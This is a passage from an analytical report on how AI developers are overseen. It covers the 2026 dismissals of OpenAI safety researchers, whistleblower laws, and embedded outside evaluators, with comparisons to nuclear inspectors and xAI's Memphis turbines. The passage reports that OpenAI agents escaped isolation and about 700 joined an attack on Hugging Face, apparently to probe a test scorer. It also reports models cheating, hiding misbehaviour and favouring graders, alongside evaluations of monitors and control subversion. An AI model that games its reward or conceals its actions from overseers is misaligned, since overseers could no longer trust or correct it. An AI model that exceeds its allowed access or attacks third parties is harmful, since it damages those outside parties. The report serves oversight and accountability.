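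By September 2026 many employees were speaking openly about danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Mikita Balesni, who was still at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes another OpenAI employee, Jasmine Wang, who said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of leading AI developers. So many signatures are good evidence that insiders were worried, but the signatories read the same arguments and heard the same rumours, so their opinions were not independent. A regulator also cannot learn from an opinion about extinction which model failed which test.

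### The dismissals of October 2026

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. They were Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable.

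The dismissals followed an inquiry into the leak to The Information. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research whom METR had hired to help study the agents' logs. They found that some of the three had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and all three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

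Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property.

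Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the executive had given her access for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove it, but the IT department had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she had reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

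OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on 9 October, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company was not more specific about its reasons.

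Most of the public facts fit both accounts. Leakers and careful researchers would both use disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The messages that might have incriminated or cleared the three no longer exist. The timing is also weak evidence, because people who campaign for outside oversight tend to know outsiders, so an honest leak inquiry would also start with them. Both accounts may be partly true, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI had not enforced against quieter colleagues.

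How OpenAI treated other employees would be better evidence. The researchers' account would be more likely if OpenAI had kept employees who used Signal in the same way but had never criticised it, and OpenAI's own account would be more likely if it had dismissed such employees for similar conduct. The members of Congress asked for similar information, giving OpenAI until 13 November to say what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

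The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Nobody has measured this, and he is not a neutral witness. But the three wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and colleagues who did not know which conduct the three had lost their jobs over would have reason to avoid anything similar. Outsiders would then receive fewer reports and might conclude that there were fewer problems.

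### Legal routes and their gaps

Until recently, no law dealt specifically with people who report risks from inside AI developers. California and the European Union have created routes for reporting these risks, and Congress is considering another.

| Route | People covered | What they may report | Recipients | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most powerful models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Ban on retaliation and gagging rules; court orders and legal fees |
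| EU AI Office channel, open since November 2025 | People with a professional link to a provider of general-purpose AI models | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office, which supervises those providers | Encrypted and, if wished, anonymous contact |
| EU whistleblower directive, applicable to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Ban on retaliation, with the burden on the employer to justify a dismissal |
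| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to deal with a specific danger to the public | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then the courts; reinstatement and back pay |

Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. But large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee could report a skipped test as a breach of the Act if the developer had committed to that test in its framework. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection is much weaker for people outside safety work. An engineer who trains models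 may be the first to notice a problem, but the Act's special protection may not cover her, and it does not cover contractors.

The October dismissals show another gap in SB 53. METR and Redwood Research are not on its list of recipients, so the Act probably would not protect an employee who told them something confidential on her own initiative. It does cover warnings to a superior. If an employee showed that such a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. To do that, it would have to produce the kind of evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

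The European directive covers many more people. It also lets them go public if authorities do not act in time or if the danger is imminent, and employers can't remove these rights through confidentiality agreements. However, it works through the national laws of EU members, and the largest American developers do most of their research in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to use European employment rights to challenge her dismissal.

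The American bill would address the Right to Warn letter's complaint more directly, because it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a danger even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

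Congress could also weaken employees' existing protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes whistleblower protections in a broad draft law that two members of the House of Representatives published in June 2026. The members have since split the draft into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that one of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach a vote in December. Employees could lose SB 53's protections unless Congress preserved them or wrote equivalent ones into the new law.

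### How often employees expose corporate fraud

Researchers have studied whistleblowing about financial fraud for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the media (13 per cent), auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

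Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to report fraud. In health care, where a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways too. SB 53 offers no such reward, and a senior AI researcher who reports could lose shares worth millions of dollars.

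These figures include only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. It compares the frauds found at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with those found at other companies. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at their predecessor's work. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest and that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud. If some stayed hidden, the true share is lower.

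Together, the two studies suggest that employees publicly expose about 6 per cent of all large corporate frauds (17 per cent of one third). This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples, and it may not apply to AI. Fraud leaves accounts that an auditor can check and breaks laws that everyone recognises, whereas an employee who reports a rushed safety test may have to persuade people that it mattered. But AI researchers often care strongly about safety and can easily find other jobs, which may make them more willing to speak.

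The SEC's experience shows why a regulator should not judge a reporting system by the number of tips. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it received a record 24,980 tips, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Everyone else together sent fewer than 11,000, below the total of about 12,300 in 2022.

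### Fewer human witnesses as AI does more of the work

Melman thought that a secret missile programme would be hard to hide because it needed thousands of workers. Automation could remove that obstacle to secrecy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a leader who replaced staff with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse or object. A small group could develop weapons without human workers who might report it. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the paper presents it as a risk governments and companies can reduce.

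A much smaller change in staffing could also affect the chance of a report. Suppose that each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. With 20 it is 18 per cent, and with five it is 5 per cent. If fear after a well-publicised dismissal halved each person's chance, the figure for 200 people would fall to 63 per cent. In practice colleagues influence one another and share the same fears, so adding people would probably help less than this calculation suggests.

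AI developers publish figures on how much of their code or research their own models produce, but these figures do not measure how many potential witnesses are lost to automation. An engineer who now approves an agent's code instead of writing it herself may still know what the code is for, although she may read it less carefully. A company might also automate most of its routine programming while the same people still decide what to train and which tests to run. A regulator would learn more from the number of people who know a project's purpose and have seen its test results.

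Automated work can leave a fuller written record than human work. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without an employee directing them, and investigators reconstructed much of what happened from the agents' chains of thought. Such records exist even if no employee dares to report, but the company decides who may read them, and OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they had done. The designs that Balesni and Korbak opposed would make the records less informative just when fewer employees are following the work.

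## Outside assessors placed inside AI developers

The October dismissals at OpenAI were a reminder that employees who report on an AI developer risk their jobs. An embedded assessor has a different employer, so the developer cannot fire her, though it can refuse to let her back in.

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and the danger often depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

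In June, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how little the older arrangement could establish. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the model, including its unedited reasoning, and told METR about some internal incidents. METR learned that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed this, since a company that catches small deceptions will probably catch large ones, but it warned that nobody could confirm this without deep access to internal systems.

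METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions or softened anything. It still told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

### Anthropic's evaluators

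On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company and let them publish their key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" too.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Accenture would lead the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business, which would test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that many details were unsettled.

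Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture also planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff on Claude. An unfavourable report on Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture sells.

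The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October, because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

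On 15 October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, desks and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

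These terms apply to METR alone. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level, so Faculty, the partner Anthropic announced first, had weaker terms. Anthropic told Reuters it keeps the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

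METR funds its own work and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who understand AI models well enough to assess them have often worked or studied with the people who build them, so some ties of this kind are harder to avoid than payment.

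### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). Several of the projects concern alignment, or how far a model does what its developers intend.

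| Assessor and host | Subject and length | Access and contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Internal tools; staff free to talk as to colleagues | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' controls; four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction and under a rule on staff conversations |
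| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts; approved staff | After redaction; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
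| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results, but it can also learn to get the reward by cheating. METR will choose its own priorities within the run it examines. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader test of its monitors, but it and METR have not settled the test's scope.

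Transluce published the most detail about its terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it said it would take no payment, although OpenAI would cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The complete findings, which the public will not see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The committee sits above OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's governing structure. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027.

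Goodfire has the clearest commercial interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compared the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent check.

METR now has agreements with both developers, so it can compare their practices, which no employee of either can do. But any mistaken assumption in its methods will affect its reports on both. The developers have worried more about leaks. One measure under discussion in October would have barred evaluators from working at two developers at once, and another would have had company employees watch the assessors work. Staff would probably say less to an assessor with a company observer in the room.

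### Apollo's terms as a reporting chain

Apollo will send six people to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The same people will see the material first-hand and compile the reports, two jobs that spy networks usually separate. This removes several steps at which information would be retold, but OpenAI has a say at most of the remaining steps.

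Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitor was off for a weekend while staff were using an unreleased model. Nobody can be sure the model attempted nothing during those two days, so the gap bears directly on Apollo's third claim.

Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. This limit keeps six people from taking on too much and fixes in advance what would count as a failure. But if the weekend falls outside the agreed period, Apollo will miss the gap even if everything in its report is true.

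OpenAI may withhold records from Apollo's researchers because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold them merely because they look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Withholding records can prevent a leak that would help rivals or criminals. But Apollo cannot easily check OpenAI's reason, because it would have to see the records to know whether they were sensitive or only embarrassing.

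OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, so the engineer may not be on the list. If an employee who is not on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This reduces leaks and directs the assessors to people who know the subject. But it has the same weakness as the interviews in the Hmong camps, where interpreters and leaders could choose whom investigators met. Even if the approved staff are all honest, they may share a team, a manager and a version of events. If the engineer is not on the list, she would have to reveal to her employer that she had something to say, so she might stay silent.

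If she is on the list and tells Apollo about the weekend, Apollo may not publish what it learned from the conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. The rule is a good defence against false alarms, because an employee may have misunderstood a maintenance notice or be repeating a colleague's complaint, and nobody outside could test her account. If American agencies had applied such a rule to Curveball, they could not have used most of what he told them about mobile plants.

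The same rule produces misses when testimony is the only evidence. If the monitor left no log, Apollo could report the gap only if OpenAI attested to it. OpenAI would have little reason to withhold attestation from statements that made it look careful, but its lawyers might object to less flattering ones. If staff described eight safeguards that worked and eight that failed, and OpenAI attested to all the successes and half the failures, readers would see eight successes and four failures. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

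An attestation is also weaker evidence than independent proof. It makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, which may discourage lying, but it adds no second observation if the company's lawyers only asked the same engineer. Similarly, the German service's official support for Curveball added no second observation to his account.

OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redactions protect real secrets, including descriptions of how to defeat a monitor, which could be dangerous to publish. But when readers can't see the evidence, they have to judge a conclusion mainly by the assessor's reputation.

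Apollo considers the right to explain the limits of its assessment essential, and says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to this. How Apollo uses the right deserves close attention, because "We found no attempted subversion" would mean much more if Apollo had seen a complete set of records than if the developer had refused three requests and a weekend of records was missing.

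### The argument over employee-level access

Critics said that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access in its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She valued interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. Slack would serve a similar purpose, since staff discuss problems there that nobody has yet put in a formal document.

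Others objected to the subjects chosen. OpenAI itself noted that METR's project was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

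OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they had learned informally.

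The critics are right about the promise, because someone who may talk only to approved colleagues, about agreed subjects, for six weeks does not have an employee's access. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord it had signed in late September, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should be done. OpenAI has a stronger case that the work is worth doing. An assessor can find that a model cheated in a training run without access to Slack, and METR's access to the company's largest run goes well beyond what it had in June. The narrow terms do the most harm when an assessor needs to find out what managers knew or whether staff followed a procedure.

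A lack of standards also doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR broader terms a month earlier. But Anthropic's terms are new too, and Anthropic chooses which evaluators get them.

The assessors had little power to insist on more. On 30 September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked the necessary access or resources. Seven weeks later it accepted limited access as a first step. An assessor who refuses poor terms gets no access, and one who publishes harsh findings may not be invited again. A court, unlike the assessors, can order a company to produce documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems.

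### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's investigation of the July breach would have relied on partial records if it had ended after the two days OpenAI planned for it. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done and written. They noticed gaps in the data, and the visit grew to six days over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip.

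OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. This was far too much material for the researchers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reporting chain now included a new kind of intermediary that could make the same mistake in thousands of documents.

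In a report published on 26 August, METR concluded that the agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability, seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. An obvious alternative was that they wanted to steal the answers. Either aim could have led them to break into the same target, so the researchers had to rely on what the agents had written to themselves and to each other to judge which was right.

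Those records are more direct than anything investigators had in Laos or Iraq, because they date from the event and nobody wrote them for an interviewer. But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, and OpenAI's agents had sometimes hidden what they were doing. The 700 agents also weren't independent witnesses, because they shared the same training and read each other's messages. One agent's guess about the scorer could spread until it looked like a common motive.

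Earlier research makes METR's explanation more believable. Apollo and OpenAI had found that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what a user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. Agents with that tendency would focus heavily on the scorer. An observer prone to the fundamental attribution error might instead infer hostility from the damage. The same research could also have led METR's team to expect a focus on scoring and to notice it more readily.

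METR worded the conclusion cautiously. "Seemed" marks it as an inference, and "mainly" allows for agents with other aims. It is best read as the most likely account of what most of the attacking agents were trying to do. It does not explain why OpenAI failed to stop them, which depended on people's decisions. A transcript can show what an agent wrote, but an investigator who wants to know why managers accepted weak monitoring has to question employees and read their messages.

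OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. In June METR had said that OpenAI's review led to no change in tone. The researchers stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry was reasonable, but it gives developers some influence over reports even when they don't ask for changes.

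### Resident inspectors and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

American nuclear plants have had permanent outside observers since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. They walk through the plant, read its records, attend meetings and send their findings to a regional office.

Federal rules give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspectors at nuclear plants much of what the AI assessors have had to negotiate. A plant must provide office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC employs and assigns the inspectors, limits how long they stay at one plant, and bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates. The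 industry pays most of the agency's costs through fees, but no plant chooses or pays its own inspectors. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down.

Even so, inspectors missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it about seven inches long and up to five inches wide. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still contained the high-pressure water, which it was not designed to do alone.

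The corrosion had gone on for several years and left signs. Boric acid had built up on the reactor lid. Deposits clogged air coolers in the reactor building, and workers had to keep changing the filters on its radiation monitors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the failure in 2004. It found that the resident inspectors had known about some of these signs, including deposits on the lid and clogged monitors, but had not realised they could indicate a serious problem. They therefore did not pass on everything they had seen to NRC colleagues, some of whom might have understood it.

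These observers faced the same problem as the refrigeration technician with the chillers, although they were well trained and had a legal right to go almost anywhere. Each sign had an innocent explanation. Small leaks of borated water were familiar at plants of this type, and the measured leakage was below the legal limit. Recognising the problem also required someone to connect the deposits, the coolers and the filters, and nobody did so in time.

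The NRC's specialists missed another chance. In August 2001, after inspections had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles at another plant, the agency asked operators how they had checked theirs and urged those with the most at-risk plants to inspect by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed this finding.

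The operator had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. Although the agency had daily access, its headquarters still relied on the company's letters about a part of the reactor that people could examine only during a shutdown.

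Davis-Besse does not show that resident inspectors achieve little, because it was one failure in a system covering about 100 reactors, and faults that operators fix because an inspector noticed them seldom make the news. Having inspectors on site also made it easier for the NRC to supervise repairs once it knew what was wrong, and the NRC used its authority to keep the plant shut until March 2004.

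METR's six-person team at Anthropic has comparable access but no power to stop a training run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell was giving a quick opinion, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not recognise what they saw, even though a nuclear reactor is far better understood than an AI model.

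After the discovery, the NRC trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, and in February 2003 it ordered operators of similar plants to inspect their reactor lids on a fixed schedule. Such an order resembles Apollo's four claims because it directs people to check for a particular fault whether or not anyone suspects it. This works for faults that somebody has already thought of. To find others, an assessor needs to be able to see much of the organisation, talk freely, and consult specialists about something odd before she knows what it means.

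## Gas turbines in Memphis and smuggled AI chips

The inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion even though they could enter almost any room in the plant. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, couldn't get past the fence of a local data centre, but they noticed equipment that its owner had not told the public about. The owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, was building the data centre to train its chatbot Grok. It was later called Colossus 1. The local Chamber of Commerce announced the project at a press conference on 5 June 2024, after local officials had negotiated with xAI in private for months. The public heard little about where the electricity would come from.

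### Counting turbines from outside the fence

xAI soon began installing gas turbines, which burn methane to drive generators. Residents saw rows of them and told the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm. On 1 August SELC asked the county health department for any air-pollution permits covering the site, and the department had none. Much of this chronology comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. SELC later represented people suing xAI, so it was not a neutral observer, but its main claims rest on photographs and official records that others could check.

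xAI had started the turbines under an exemption that allowed it to run them for 364 days without a permit, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April SELC and SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. Within days Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 of them were running. SELC arranged another flight with a camera that records heat, and on 24 April saw more than 30 in operation.

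County officials said the turbines did not need a permit. In June SELC notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. The company said the turbines would have equipment to reduce emissions and pointed to its investment and the jobs it was creating. It then removed 20 turbines and obtained a permit for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The threat of a lawsuit may have prompted the removal, but the first turbines were also reaching the end of their 364 days. Campaigners appealed against the permit, and in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one, the Tri-State Defender reported.

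By then xAI had more turbines a few miles away. In July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the company's second data centre, Colossus 2. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November, which SELC calls the first public sign that turbines were running there without permits. The state regulator already knew about the plan. It had written in July that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary".

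Journalists then flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that turbines like these need permits. Images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running, according to DroneXL (2026).

The numbers in the dispute are easy to confuse because they count different things.

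| Date | Site | Turbines | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Memphis | 15 | xAI's permit application |
| 9 April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | Turbines visible from the air |
| Mid-April 2025 | Memphis | 15 | Turbines running, according to the mayor |
| 24 April 2025 | Memphis | More than 30 | Turbines running in thermal images |
| 2 July 2025 | Memphis | 15 | Turbines the county permitted |
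| Late January 2026 | Southaven | At least 15 | Turbines running in thermal images |
| 10 March 2026 | Southaven | 41 | Turbines the state permitted |
| 7 April 2026 | Southaven | At least 27 | Turbines on site, according to the NAACP |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 59 | Turbines installed, according to a press report |
| October 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Turbines at issue in the lawsuit, according to a press report |

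### What photographs and heat can establish

The photographs of 9 April showed 35 turbines at the Memphis site, but not whether they were running. The mayor's statement implied that 20 were idle. The thermal images tested this, because a turbine that has been off for days is no hotter than its surroundings. SELC took the thermal images up to two weeks after the photographs, so xAI could have started more turbines after the mayor spoke. Even if it did, his figure was no longer true by the public hearing on the permit the next day.

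Neither kind of image could show how much electricity the turbines produced. According to the NAACP's complaint, the 27 Southaven turbines have a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. Operators can run turbines below full power or keep some in reserve, so a count of hot exhausts gives only an upper limit on what the turbines generated. The data centre could have used more than that, because data centres can also draw power from the grid.

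Assuming each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 495 megawatts could run roughly 250,000 to 500,000 chips. Musk has said that Colossus 2 will have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). An analyst could use the turbines to check whether the site had enough power for that many chips, but not to learn how many were running or what they were computing.

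SELC cites a study based on NASA data, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that turbines emit, rose by 3 per cent after xAI arrived in Memphis. The data centre is near factories and a gas-fired power station, so the rise is weak evidence of how much pollution xAI added. The thermal images are much better evidence that the turbines were emitting something.

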